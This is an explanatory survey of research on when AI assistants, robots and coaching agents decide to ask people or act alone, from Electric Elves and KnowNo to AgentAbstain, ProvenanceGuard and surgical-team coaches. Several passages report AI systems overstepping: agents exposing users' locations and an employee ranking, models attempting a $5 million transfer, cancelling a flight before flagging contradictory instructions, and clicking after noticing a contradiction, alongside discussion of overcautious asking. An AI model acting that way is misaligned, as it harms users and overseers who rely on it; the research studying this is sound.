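It makes sense for Friday to take a decision back from the user when each further minute of delay starts to do more harm, for example because people have arrived in the meeting room, or when a reply becomes less likely. If the harm per minute and the chance of a reply in any minute both stay constant, Friday has the same reason to wait after ten minutes as after one, so if it was right to ask, it should keep waiting.

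The researchers modelled Friday's decisions about each meeting as a Markov decision process with about 2,800 states, covering things like the time, the user's location and whether they had replied. The solution gave Friday an action for every state, so it could change course when its user left the office. The program effectively prohibited a fourth postponement of the same meeting. In an example from *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002), Friday asks the user five minutes before the meeting, waits at the scheduled start time, and postpones the meeting by 15 minutes if the user still hasn't arrived five minutes later.

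Scerri and colleagues then varied the penalties to see how often Friday would ask. It asked in the most states when the penalty for rescheduling was moderate. When that penalty was low, a mistake did little harm, so Friday could act alone. When it was very high, leaving the meeting time unchanged was clearly right. The penalty for keeping colleagues waiting had a similar effect, but when it was high, Friday stopped asking because waiting for a reply would do too much harm, even though its own decisions were poor. A system may therefore ask few questions because it is confident in its decisions or because it has no time to wait for answers.

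### Seven months in one research group

About ten people used Electric Elves between June and December 2000, and their agents ran day and night. Scerri and colleagues report that the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of those changes without the user. Chalupsky and colleagues give different totals. They report that the agents monitored 1,128 meetings and that 285 were rescheduled, 230 automatically by the agents and 55 by hand. The papers don't explain the difference, but in both accounts the agents made many decisions alone and people still intervened regularly.

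After the researchers replaced the decision trees, none of the four serious failures happened again. The remaining mistakes were usually small, such as asking a few minutes too early. Group members sent very few emails about being late, and agents chose the presenter in five of the seven research-meeting auctions that Scerri and colleagues list. The costs and the pattern of bids in these auctions hardly varied from week to week. The researchers found that three lines of code closed the auctions at about the same time as the full planning program, by waiting a while for the human leader and then deciding.

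These results come from the designers' own use of the system, without a comparison group. They are good evidence that the new version avoided the old failures, but they don't show how often the users would have decided differently. The planner also assumed that every reply was correct, which would be false if a user promised to arrive in 15 minutes and took 30.

The project had problems that better timing couldn't solve. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a retrospective on what went wrong, lists privacy and office social norms among its main lessons. The agents posted their users' locations on a web page. According to the AI Incident Database's *Machine Personal Assistants Failed to Maintain Social Norms*, they also revealed a ranking of employees that the system used to settle clashes between meetings. A formula that counts only delays and bad decisions leaves out this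 kind of harm.

### What the assistants didn't know about their users

LookOut estimated what the user wanted, and Friday estimated where the user was, how soon they would reply and how much a delay would cost. Neither system had an explicit model of what the user expected it to do. Friday's planner had an entry for what "the team" expected, but this was just the currently scheduled meeting time. Neither assistant could therefore check whether its chosen action conflicted with the user's mental model.

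Suppose a user is ten minutes late and assumes her colleagues will start without her. Friday gets no reply and postpones the meeting. This may be the best available decision according to the formula, and she may be glad of it, but Friday has no way to predict that she will be surprised. LookOut also can't predict the user's surprise when it opens a calendar she wanted but didn't expect to see.

Designers had practical reasons for leaving people's expectations out of these assistants. In *Resolving conflicts in collaborative human-computer interaction* (1999), St. Amant observed that software can model a person only "to a limited and unreliable degree". Reply times are easier to measure, and an assistant can learn them without knowing why someone is slow to answer.

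Users of Electric Elves could supply some of the missing information as rules. Some rules prohibited an agent from moving meetings to lunchtime, and others required it to ask before acting in certain situations. Rules like these are still in use. Microsoft (2026) announced that its Copilot assistant could accept or decline meetings automatically, based on instructions the user writes in ordinary language. But a rule covers only situations the user anticipated.

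Users of Electric Elves learned to predict what their agents would do. Some began arriving a minute or two early, in case their agent, Friday, classed them as late and postponed the meeting.

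## Language-model planners that ask when they are unsure

Language models are often overconfident, which is a problem for thresholds like LookOut's. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) set the threshold in a way that works even when the confidence scores are unreliable. Their system, KnowNo, uses a language model to plan a robot's next action and asks a person unless only one option meets the threshold. They knew of no earlier use of the underlying statistical method in language-model planning.

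### How KnowNo decides to ask

Ren and colleagues turned planning into a multiple-choice question because longer sentences tend to have lower probabilities, so comparing whole sentences would favour short plans. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The language model writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D, and the program adds option E, "an option not listed here". The program then prompts the model to choose the right option and uses the probability of each letter as that option's score.

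The robot keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold. If exactly one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks for help, usually by having the person choose among the remaining options. With a threshold of 0.25, and ignoring option E for simplicity, it works like this:

| Scores for A, B, C and D | Options that pass | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 | A and B | Asks the person to choose |
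| 0.80, 0.12, 0.05, 0.03 | A | Carries out A |

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, which uses past examples to decide how low an option's score must be before the planner can safely ignore that option. The researchers collect N example scenarios, label the correct option in each, and rank the model's scores for the correct options from highest to lowest. If ε is the failure rate they will accept, the threshold is the score whose rank is (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up to a whole number.

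For example, suppose the correct options in nine scenarios scored 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.72, 0.61, 0.43, 0.25 and 0.08, and the acceptable failure rate is 20%. The threshold is the eighth-highest score (10 × 0.8 = 8), which is 0.25. In a tenth scenario of the same kind, the correct option's score is equally likely to take any rank among the ten. It meets the threshold if it ranks eighth or higher, which has an 80% probability. This holds even if the model's scores are inaccurate.

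Ren and colleagues used 400 examples. Labeling them took about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for longer tasks. They made the threshold slightly stricter so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of the example sets they might have drawn. For a task with several steps, they recorded the lowest score that any correct step received, which makes the guarantee cover the whole task.

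### What the guarantee covers

If its assumptions hold, KnowNo completes at least the chosen share of new tasks, counting those where a person helped. It assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the examples, so a robot calibrated in one kitchen may need new examples in another. It also assumes that the text given to the language model describes the relevant objects and that the robot can physically carry out its plans.

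The person must also always answer correctly. If a robot asked for help in 67% of its tasks and people chose wrongly in 10% of those tasks, its success rate could fall by up to 6.7 percentage points.

The guarantee is an average over all tasks, so a robot with an 85% target could handle nearly every common request and still fail on most requests of some rare kind. It could also reach its target by asking about everything, so the success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the robot asks.

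A weaker model makes the robot ask for help more often. In kitchen tasks, GPT-3.5 tended to prefer options D and E to A and B, whatever they contained. KnowNo still chose the right plan 87% of the time with this model. However, it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with Google's PaLM-2L.

### Results with the robots of 2023

In simulation, a robot arm followed vague instructions, such as to move "a few blocks" or to put a block "next to" a bowl when the person meant a particular side. With a target success rate of 85%, KnowNo came closest overall. The main alternative added options until their combined scores reached a set total, which works only if the scores are accurate. At some levels of success, KnowNo needed 24% less help than this method.

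Ren and colleagues then tested real robots. One sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which were given to the language model. Another picked up objects in an office kitchen and put them in drawers or bins. The targets were 75% for sorting and 85% for the kitchen task.

| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Needed help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% of trials |
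| Sorting, combined scores | 76% | 72% | 100% of trials |
| Sorting, never asks | 41% | 38% | None |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen, combined scores | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | None |

Asking nearly doubled the success rate in sorting, but few people would want a robot that needs help in 92% of its tasks. The kitchen robot planned well enough to meet its target but missed it because it sometimes failed to carry out the right plan. These results are from 2023 models, and a model that gave the right option a high score more often would ask fewer questions.

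### Sure of an action the person doesn't want

Suppose someone asks the robot to clear the kitchen counter, where there is a jar of sourdough starter that its owner has kept alive for years. The starter looks like cloudy, bubbling paste. The language model scores putting it in the compost at 0.80, putting it in the fridge at 0.12, leaving it where it is at 0.05, and putting it in the landfill bin at 0.03. Only the compost passes the threshold, so the robot throws the starter away without asking.

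The robot was sure, so a test of its uncertainty had nothing to detect. A planner can be sure or unsure, and in either case its action can match or conflict with the person's expectations, so four combinations are possible.

| | The person expects the planner's choice | The person expects something else |
|---|---|---|
| **The planner is sure** | It puts a rotten apple in the compost, as the person expected. | It throws away the starter without asking. |
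| **The planner is unsure** | It asks which bowl to heat, although its first choice was right. | It asks which bowl to heat, and the answer corrects its first choice. |

An uncertainty test distinguishes the rows of this table. A conflict test distinguishes the columns, so it needs some estimate of what the person expects, such as the causal graph the repair assistant uses.

KnowNo does use some information about people, because the labels in its examples record what they wanted. If the options the owner wanted had often received low scores in those examples, the threshold would have been lower. With a threshold of 0.05, three of the options for the jar would pass and the robot would ask. But the robot would apply the same threshold to every other decision and ask about many things that were already clear.

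The guarantee limits how often the robot makes a mistake like this one, but it doesn't show which action is the mistake. If people always answer correctly, planning fails only when the option they wanted scored too low to pass. An 85% target allows this in 15% of tasks, and the robot may be very confident in some of those tasks.

The two tests also call for different questions. An unsure robot needs information, so it can ask "Which bowl?" A robot that is sure but expects an objection should say what it is about to do and why, for example that it plans to throw the jar away because the contents look spoiled. The owner can then correct it, or the robot may be right, as AlphaGo was about move 37, and its explanation may change the owner's mind.

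### Is the action difficult or the request unclear?

KnowNo needs the probability of each answer, which many commercial language models don't provide. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) instead has the model write two numbers at every step. Action confidence is the model's estimate of how likely its action is to help complete the task. Request uncertainty is its estimate of how incomplete the user's request is, from 0 for a complete request to 1 for one that lacks critical details. If request uncertainty reaches 0.5, the agent asks the user for clarification.

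A single confidence score would mix up a difficult task with an unclear request. An agent looking for one exact shirt among hundreds of similar ones may have low confidence, but asking the customer to repeat the description won't help. If the customer has asked only for "a shirt", the agent should ask for the colour and size.

Matsnev tested five language models on online shopping and simulated household tasks, after removing details from half of the requests. For example, "Put a clean mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere". The main measure was F1, which combines the share of the agent's questions that were warranted with the share of unclear requests it caught. In the household tasks, the average F1 was 0.68, 73% higher than for agents that reported a single confidence score. In the shopping tasks, the average was 0.46.

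These scores are less impressive than the improvement suggests. Half of the requests were unclear, so an agent that always asked would catch every unclear request, and half of its questions would be warranted, for an F1 of about 0.67. The average agent barely beat that in the household tasks and did much worse in the shopping tasks. However, F1 doesn't fully count the burden of needless questions. The models also varied widely. In shopping, GLM-4.7 caught 83% of the unclear requests, and 69% of its questions were warranted. GPT-5.1 caught only 11%, and 27% of its questions were warranted.

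All five models were overconfident about their actions. The extra instructions also seemed to distract them from the task. Across five sets of tasks, the average success rate fell from 28.6% with a single confidence score to 27.0% with the two numbers. Matsnev examined tasks that only the simpler agent had completed and found that the other agent had often devoted much of its reasoning to whether the request was clear.

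Request uncertainty at least concerns what the person wants, but the model still has to detect that the request is missing information. If the model has misclassified the starter as spoiled food, it will treat "Clear the counter" as a complete request.

### Choosing questions by how much the answer tells

Once an agent decides to ask, it must find a useful question. Mechergui and Sreedharan's robot could choose from a short list of facts, but an agent that asks in ordinary language has no such list. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small language model to write questions for a larger agent. After the agent uses a tool, such as a search for a customer's order, the small model either writes a question for the user or produces no question.

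The training reward measures how much the exchange helps the small model predict the user's real goal:

reward = average log-probability of the goal's tokens after the answer − the same average before the question

If a typical token of the goal rises in probability from 0.20 to 0.30, the reward is the natural logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.41. Staying silent has a reward of 0, and a question that makes the goal harder to predict has a negative reward. A simulated user answered the questions during training and gave details only when a question was specific. Otherwise, the model could have earned rewards by asking something like "Can you tell me more?" every time.

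The model was trained on simulated retail customer service and tested on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. It raised the average success rate of five agents from 23.6% to 27.3%. It asked about 1.2 questions per task but added only 0.3 steps overall, because some agents needed fewer other steps. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered the success rate.

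Most of the improvement came from the airline tasks, where the average gain of 5.4 points amounts to fewer than three extra tasks completed per agent. Unclear requests accounted for only a small part of the failures. When the researchers gave one agent the user's full intentions at the start, its success rate rose only from 15.4% to 18.0%. The trained questioner raised it to 17.8%, so better questions could have added little more.

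When Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions the agent could ask, success was highest at intermediate limits. They suspect that further exchanges filled the agent's context with irrelevant information. Rewarding questions that another language model judged to be good lowered success on airline tasks from 14.3% to 8.0%, perhaps because a well-written question can still fail to get the information the agent needs.

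Calculating the information-gain reward requires knowing the user's true goal, which researchers have in a simulation but not for real customers. The questioner also works from the results of the agent's latest action, so it may ask too late if that action cancelled someone's order.

### Testing whether agents know when not to act

An agent that often stops may just be overcautious. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. The agent should complete one task in each pair and refuse or ask for clarification in the other. In one pair, the agent has to prepare a briefing from the approved 2024 draft of a law. In the version where it should stop, the file is labeled 2024 but the official registry lists a 2025 version.

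An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. One that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random can expect at most 25%. The reasons to stop include missing details, ambiguous or contradictory instructions, high stakes and unsuitable tools. Other reasons appear only during the task, such as a tool failure, conflicting evidence or a new risk.

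| Model | Acted correctly | Stopped correctly | Both tasks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Models that were better at completing tasks weren't generally better at stopping. The models refused about as often when the task was to change something (63%) as when it was only to report information (62%), so they didn't seem to be more careful when a mistake would do more damage. In one test, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

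When the reason to stop emerged during a task, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already given the agent that information. Other agents noticed too late, such as the seven models that cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

The study used automatically generated tasks, but human reviewers judged at least 94% of a sample to be well designed. Liu and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5.5, not newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra, which did very well on CausalDS, so 59.5% may no longer be the best score.

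Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, found an even larger gap in agents that operate apps by clicking and typing. On average, the agents succeeded at more than 70% of feasible instructions but correctly stopped for fewer than 10% of instructions that contradicted themselves or the screen, such as an instruction to click the red button when every button was blue. Some agents clicked even after describing the contradiction in their reasoning.

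A short instruction to check whether the request made sense before acting greatly helped some models. With it, GPT-5 stopped for 51% of self-contradictory instructions, up from 4%, and for 48% of instructions that contradicted the screen, up from 1%. Its success rate on feasible tasks stayed at 76%. GPT-5 could therefore recognise the problem in many of the cases where it had failed to stop, and its readiness to act was poor evidence that the action suited the user.

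### Checking the action against the request

A separate program can check an agent's action without relying on the agent's confidence. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, look for evidence in the user's request and the results of earlier steps that justifies each tool call (an instruction from the agent to another program). They distinguish three kinds of mismatch:

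| Mismatch | What the user asks | What the agent tries to do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Request $30 from Daniel | Send money to Daniel |
| Wrong parameter | Send $30 | Send $300 |
| Unjustified interpretation | "Handle" a payment request | Pay it |

Their program, ProvenanceGuard, uses a language model to look for these in turn, but only when the action would change something, such as sending an email. It first checks whether the tool is relevant to the current step. Then it tries to find the source of each value. The value doesn't have to appear word for word. For example, if the user owes two months' rent at $850 a month, the program can accept a payment of $1,700. It doesn't require a source for text the agent is supposed to compose, like the body of an email.

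Finally, the program checks whether the evidence would support a different action equally well. It withholds the agent's proposed action from the language model here, because the model might otherwise justify it. If paying and declining would both count as "handling" the request, the program blocks the payment so that the agent can ask the user. Like KnowNo, the program treats having more than one acceptable option as a reason to ask, but it counts the options that the evidence supports instead of using the planner's scores.

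She and her colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with simply asking a language model whether an action matched the request. Across 11 models, the simple method missed 44.3% of the mismatches in a set of tasks where users had mostly left out necessary information, while ProvenanceGuard missed 2.1%. In a set of office tasks, the simple method missed 32.4% and ProvenanceGuard missed 18.7%. ProvenanceGuard intervened in 13.0% of the successful office tasks, compared with 31.2% for the simple method. Some of those interventions may have been justified, because an agent can succeed by correctly guessing what an unclear request means.

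The program can catch a confident mistake, such as an extra zero in a payment. But its evidence comes from the conversation and the tools, so it has no access to expectations the user never expressed. It would save the sourdough starter only if the language model identified keeping the jar as another reasonable way to clear the counter.

### Predicting when the user will step in

Researchers can also learn about people's expectations by watching when they interrupt an agent. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University recorded 400 sessions of 20 people using a web-browsing agent. Each person did ten set tasks and ten of their own choice, and could pause the agent or take over at any point.

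People often stepped in because the agent had clicked the wrong thing or was stuck in a loop. Others realised what they wanted only when they saw the agent doing something else. Someone who had asked it to buy toothpaste, for example, might not mention a brand until it chose the wrong one. People also took over to handle difficult menus and captchas, or to prevent a mistake they had seen before.

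The researchers sorted the participants into four groups according to how often and when they intervened, how much they did themselves, and whether they gave control back. Hands-off users rarely intervened. Takeover users intervened late and usually finished the task themselves. Hands-on users intervened often and alternated with the agent. Collaborative users made short corrections, usually earlier, and then let the agent continue.

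Guo and colleagues trained language models to predict, before each action, whether the user would intervene. The models received the session history, the current web page and the agent's proposed action. Their method is closer to a conflict test than KnowNo is, because it predicts the person's reaction instead of relying on the planner's confidence.

The paper reports an improvement of 61.4% to 63.4% in prediction accuracy over the same models before training, which were right only 18% to 24% of the time. The best trained model was right 85.3% of the time, the same as if it had always predicted "no intervention", because people intervened at only about one step in seven.

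F1 is more informative here because it gives no credit for ignoring interventions. The trained model scored 0.30, compared with 0.26 for always predicting an intervention and 0.29 for Gemini 2.5 Pro without special training. The test contained only about 37 interventions, so these differences are too small to show much.

The researchers built the predictions into a browser extension that asked for the user's input only when an intervention seemed likely. Sixteen people, including four from the original group, used it and rated it on measures such as control, effort and whether its behaviour matched their preferences. Their ratings were on average 36.8% higher than the original group's ratings of the earlier agent. This is encouraging, but most of them had never used the earlier agent, and the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two systems. The higher ratings also don't show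 that the extension asked at the right moments, since people may have just liked being asked less often.

Predicting interventions also differs from predicting conflicts. Someone who solves a captcha for the agent may agree completely with what it is doing. People can also influence an agent without interrupting it. *'Here, Let Me Help'*, a laboratory study of 30 people working with web agents, counts cases where users guided the agent or prepared the web page while it kept running. A model trained only on pauses and takeovers would treat these cases as steps where the user was satisfied.

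Hands-off users are the hardest to predict. Guo and colleagues left them out of the training and test data because these users provided no interventions to learn from. Some may have agreed with everything the agent did, while others may not have been watching closely enough to notice its mistakes.

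## Surgical and rescue teams whose members hold different models

An AI that watches a surgical team has to model several people, unlike an agent that predicts when its one user will interrupt. The dangerous mismatch may be between two team members. For example, one may expect a drug to go in slowly while another is about to inject it all at once, and neither has noticed the difference. In these studies, the AI mostly estimates each person's mental model, compares the estimates and decides whether to speak up, rather than carrying out the task itself.

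### Models that fit together

In 1993 the psychologists Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse used shared mental models to explain how expert teams make decisions. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) reports that later research found teams with similar models tend to perform better because their members can anticipate one another's needs. The field study of 71 combat teams mentioned earlier fits this finding, although long practice together could have produced both the similar models and the good results.

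Team members don't need identical mental models. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes teams whose members' knowledge overlaps only partly. A surgeon doesn't need to know how to run an anaesthetic, but the surgeon and the anaesthesiologist need the same idea of what happens next.

Researchers have often measured whether people and AI systems share a mental model by asking people how well they and their teammate understand each other. Two people can both give a high rating and still hold different models. Srivastava and colleagues instead checked whether people's answers matched the computer's when the two were produced independently. Participants directing a simulated Mars landing decided whether conditions were safe and whether to go ahead with a planned trajectory, and only then saw the computer's answers. Those who had first seen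 information about the weather, satellites and entry angle made better judgements and were better at recognising where the computer went wrong.

Agreement is a good measure for the question about conditions, because the computer always answered it correctly. But in half of the experiment, its advice on the trajectory was right only 60% of the time. Someone who always agreed with it would have appeared to share its understanding perfectly, but would have been wrong on 40% of those landings.

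### A drug that must go in slowly

A surgical team can't stop to fill in questionnaires, so Seo, Shah and colleagues tried to infer each member's mental model from that person's actions (*Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare*, 2021). They tested the idea on two computer simulations based on heart surgery.

Heart surgery patients receive heparin to prevent clotting. Once the heart-lung machine is no longer needed, the surgeon asks for protamine, which reverses the heparin. Heparin is always injected all at once, but protamine must be given over 5 to 10 minutes because it can cause a life-threatening reaction. A trainee anaesthesiologist may assume that both drugs are given the same way, and a sterile drape stops the surgeon from seeing the mistake. This happened in at least one real operation, even though a senior anaesthesiologist was supervising. In the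 simulation, injecting protamine all at once caused an adverse reaction 80% of the time.

The trainee's hidden model, x, is either "gradual" or "all at once". The AI coach can observe the state of the operation, s, which includes how much protamine the patient has received, and every action, a. It also has a policy π(a | s, x) for each person, which is the probability of each action given the state and that person's model. By Bayes' rule,

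p(x | actions) ∝ p(x) × π(a₁ | s₁, x) × π(a₂ | s₂, x) × …

The coach does this calculation separately for each member. The patient's responses drop out of the formula because they depend on what people do, not on what people think.

Before the surgeon asks for protamine, the main clue to the trainee's mental model is how often the trainee talks. Seo and colleagues assumed that a trainee who understands the task will ask questions and give updates more often. Suppose a trainee with the right model speaks in 60% of time steps, a trainee with the wrong model speaks in 30%, and both models are equally likely at first. The probability of three silent steps is 0.4³ = 0.064 with the right model and 0.7³ = 0.343 with the wrong one. After three silent steps, the probability that the trainee has the wrong model therefore rises from 50% to 84%.

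The coach then picks the most probable model for each member and reports a misalignment if they differ. It would do so whether the surgeon or the trainee was mistaken, but the simulated surgeon always expected a gradual dose, so the coach only had to infer what the trainee believed.

### Recall and false alarms

Seo and colleagues generated 300 simulated operations, and the team members' mental models differed in 155 of them. They tested the coach when the surgeon requested protamine, while there was still time to prevent the error. It caught 119 of the 155 cases, a recall of 76.8%. They don't report a false-alarm rate, but the overall accuracy of 66.3% implies a rate of about 45%.

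| | Coach reports a misalignment | Coach reports none |
|---|---|---|
| **Models differ (155)** | 119 | 36 |
| **Models agree (145)** | About 65 | About 80 |

The coach therefore raised a false alarm in about 45% of the operations where nothing was wrong. Seo and colleagues argue that false alarms matter less when a life is at stake, and one unnecessary question about protamine would take only seconds. However, half of the simulated trainees had the wrong model. If the true share were 1 in 100 and the coach's error rates stayed the same, it would raise almost 58 false alarms for every mistake it caught. A coach programmed with that lower share would raise fewer alarms but also miss more mistakes. In the example above, three silent steps would raise the probability of a wrong model from 1% to only 5%.

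A coach that speaks up in 61% of operations also has a simple competitor. The surgeon could say "slowly, please" every time.

The other simulation involved two nurses. The scrub nurse, who must stay in the sterile area, asks the circulating nurse to fetch either sutures from a cabinet or a scalpel from a storage room. The coach can tell that a request was made but not which item was requested, so it has to infer what each nurse has in mind from the state of the operation and the direction the circulating nurse walks. Its recall was 75.9% five steps after the request and 98.5% by the end of the task, but by then the wrong tool may already have arrived. Seo and colleagues reported only recall for this task, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

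The coach had access to the same policies that generated the simulated behaviour, which is the most favourable test possible. Real trainees may be quiet because they are concentrating, or may talk a lot and still be wrong.

### Deciding whether to interrupt

The group next learned the policies from data and worked out when a mismatch is worth mentioning. In *Socratic*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) combined these parts into a coaching system and tested it on people.

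To train Socratic, 40 people played two online games, each with a robot teammate, and clicked on the place they were heading for. Socratic used 30% of these clicks as labels to learn how people with a given intention behave. In Movers, two teammates carry three heavy boxes to a truck, and each box needs both of them. In Flood, a police car and a fire engine rescue seven people at three sites. Some sites need both vehicles and others only one. The players can't talk, and they see only part of the map, while the coach sees all of it.

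Having different intentions is no longer enough for a conflict, since in Flood it is often best to split up. Socratic interrupts if

expected score with the best joint plan − expected score with the current intentions > c + δ

Here c is the penalty for interrupting and δ is a safety margin. In Movers, c was one time step and δ was five, so Socratic interrupted only if the expected saving was more than six steps. In Flood, the researchers set c to zero because lives were at stake, and δ to 0.1. When Socratic interrupted, it paused the game and recommended a move, which the player could ignore.

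In a randomised trial, 30 people played with the coach and 30 without.

| | Without coach | With coach | Interruptions per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Movers** (150 minus the steps taken) | 78.6 | 90.8 | 3.9 |
| **Flood** (people rescued, out of 7) | 5.3 | 6.1 | 2.3 |

Both differences are statistically significant, and the Movers score already includes a one-step penalty for each interruption. The coach also reduced the standard deviation of the Movers results from 21.7 to 8.4, so it probably prevented some very bad games. Players rated the coach an average of 3.81 out of 5 for Movers and 3.28 for Flood, where one complaint was that its advice came too late.

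This is better evidence than the surgical simulations because real people were playing. But each "team" was one person and a robot, and the coach could see things the player couldn't, so some of the benefit may have come from good directions from a coach with a full map. To separate that effect from the effect of inferring intentions, the researchers would have needed another group whose coach gave the same kind of directions without making those inferences. The model used to infer intentions was also fairly rough. When told to aim for the campsite in Flood, the simulated player completed a rescue there within 20 steps only 38% of the time.

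### Rescuers with swapped legends

The US defence research agency DARPA ran a larger programme called ASIST (Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams). In it, teams of three people searched for victims in a collapsed building in the video game Minecraft.

In one experiment, the researchers deliberately gave three players conflicting legends for the numbered markers they could leave at doorways to tell each other what was inside. For two of the players, marker 1 meant "no victim here" and marker 2 meant "regular victim here". The third player's legend swapped these meanings, and none of the players knew that the legends might differ.

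Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard (2021), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*, built an AI agent, ToMCAT, to work out during the mission which player had the swapped legend. It tracked which victims appeared on each player's screen and which markers the player then put down. If a player sees a victim and places marker 1 a moment later, they probably have the swapped legend. But the team may have agreed on one meaning over voice chat, so ToMCAT kept a separate probability for the legend the team had adopted. This let it account for players who placed markers against their own legend.

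Over 52 missions, ToMCAT identified the right player 65% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. On 12 further missions that human observers also judged, ToMCAT was right 41% of the time and the observers 33%. That difference is about one mission, which is too small to conclude that ToMCAT does this better than people. When the observers all agreed, they were more accurate than ToMCAT, but that comparison covers fewer missions.

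In a mission where players used many markers, ToMCAT reached high confidence about 200 seconds into the 15 minutes, early enough to warn the team. In other missions it had little evidence. One player used marker 2 for rooms full of rubble, which ToMCAT counted as evidence of the swapped legend. It also couldn't use the players' conversations. It had a big advantage over a real coach because it was given the fact that exactly one player had a different legend, and what the difference was. ToMCAT never told the players what it inferred, so the experiment doesn't show whether a warning would have helped.

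### What the advisers said, and whether it helped

A later ASIST study let AI systems send messages to the teams. *TRIBE* (2026) describes how teams of a medic, an engineer and a transporter completed two missions with one of six AI advisers, a human adviser or no adviser. In *The Role of Artificial Theory of Mind in Supporting Human-Agent Teaming Interactions*, Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023) sorted the AI advisers' messages by content. A companion paper, *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* (Williams, Bendell and colleagues, 2023), compared more of the categories with the teams' scores.

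| Type of message | Example | Share of all messages | Correlation between a team's share of these messages and its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | "Great job adapting your behavior!" | 30.2% | −0.24 |
| What a player seems to think or need | "it seems you need some help" | 14.5% | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Mission status | "There are 3 minutes left." | 6.5% | +0.25 |
| Sharing information | Stabilised victims are waiting for transport | 3.2% | +0.32 |

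Williams and colleagues also found that teams that received more messages about what someone seemed to think tended to score lower (r = −0.286). They suggest that the messages may have repeated what people already knew or interfered with their own thinking about their teammates. But an adviser probably sends messages such as "it seems you need some help" more often to struggling teams, which would produce the same correlation. The weak result for the share of messages also makes it less certain that the messages did harm.

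How often the advisers gave encouragement may plausibly explain the finding about it. One team received the message "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in a 15-minute mission. The six advisers differed in what they said and how often, so all of these correlations may partly reflect other differences among the advisers.

Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023), who built one of the advisers, report in *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions* that the 13 teams that worked with it had the worst mission scores in the study but the best ratings for collective effort. The adviser had a model of teamwork but not of the rescue task, and it intervened less than any other. The teams it advised had also started with weaker gaming skills.

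Its messages had uneven results. After it pointed out that a player was ignoring a teammate's requests, the problem became less frequent in 12 of 18 missions. When it asked the team to help someone with many unanswered requests, the situation improved in only 2 of 20.

Across the study, teams with a human adviser didn't do significantly better than teams with none, which suggests that the task left little room for any adviser to help. Gurney (2026) makes a related criticism of ASIST in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*. Participants could do well without much social interaction, so an AI's ability to reason about minds was largely redundant, although the advisers still made useful contributions. Gurney, who had worked on the adviser with the worst scores, argues that an AI should reason about minds only when the situation calls for it. At a minimum,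 the people involved must have different information, because otherwise there is nothing to infer.

The criticism applies more to the adviser study than to the one with swapped legends. In the adviser study, every player's markers had the same meanings, and a program could choose the messages associated with higher scores by counting victims and tracking the time. In the study with swapped legends, a program that ignored individual beliefs could not have found the problem.

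In a later ASIST study about bomb disposal, Bendell and colleagues found that a team's performance had no significant effect on how its members saw their AI adviser, so asking teams whether they liked their adviser wouldn't be enough to tell whether it helped.

### A better AI that makes the pair worse

A person and an AI can also form a team, in which the person needs to know when to trust the AI. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned that the software is reliable for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor keeps trusting its predictions for them.

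The researchers tested this with a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. Players could accept its answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or play safe and earn nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting earned nothing on average. To make money, players had to learn which objects Marvin misjudged, for example blue squares.

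Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. The payoffs show how much the update could hurt in the extreme case where all Marvin's remaining mistakes are new.

| Player's mental model of Marvin | Marvin's accuracy | Earnings per 100 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, before the update | 80% | $3.20 |
| Out of date, after the update | 85% | $0.20 |
| Correct again, after relearning | 85% | $3.40 |

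The improvement is worth 20 cents per 100 objects, but a player loses $3.00 per 100 until they notice the change. In the experiment, players whose update introduced new mistakes did worse than players who got no update. Players did better if the update only removed mistakes, for example if Marvin now failed only on small blue squares.

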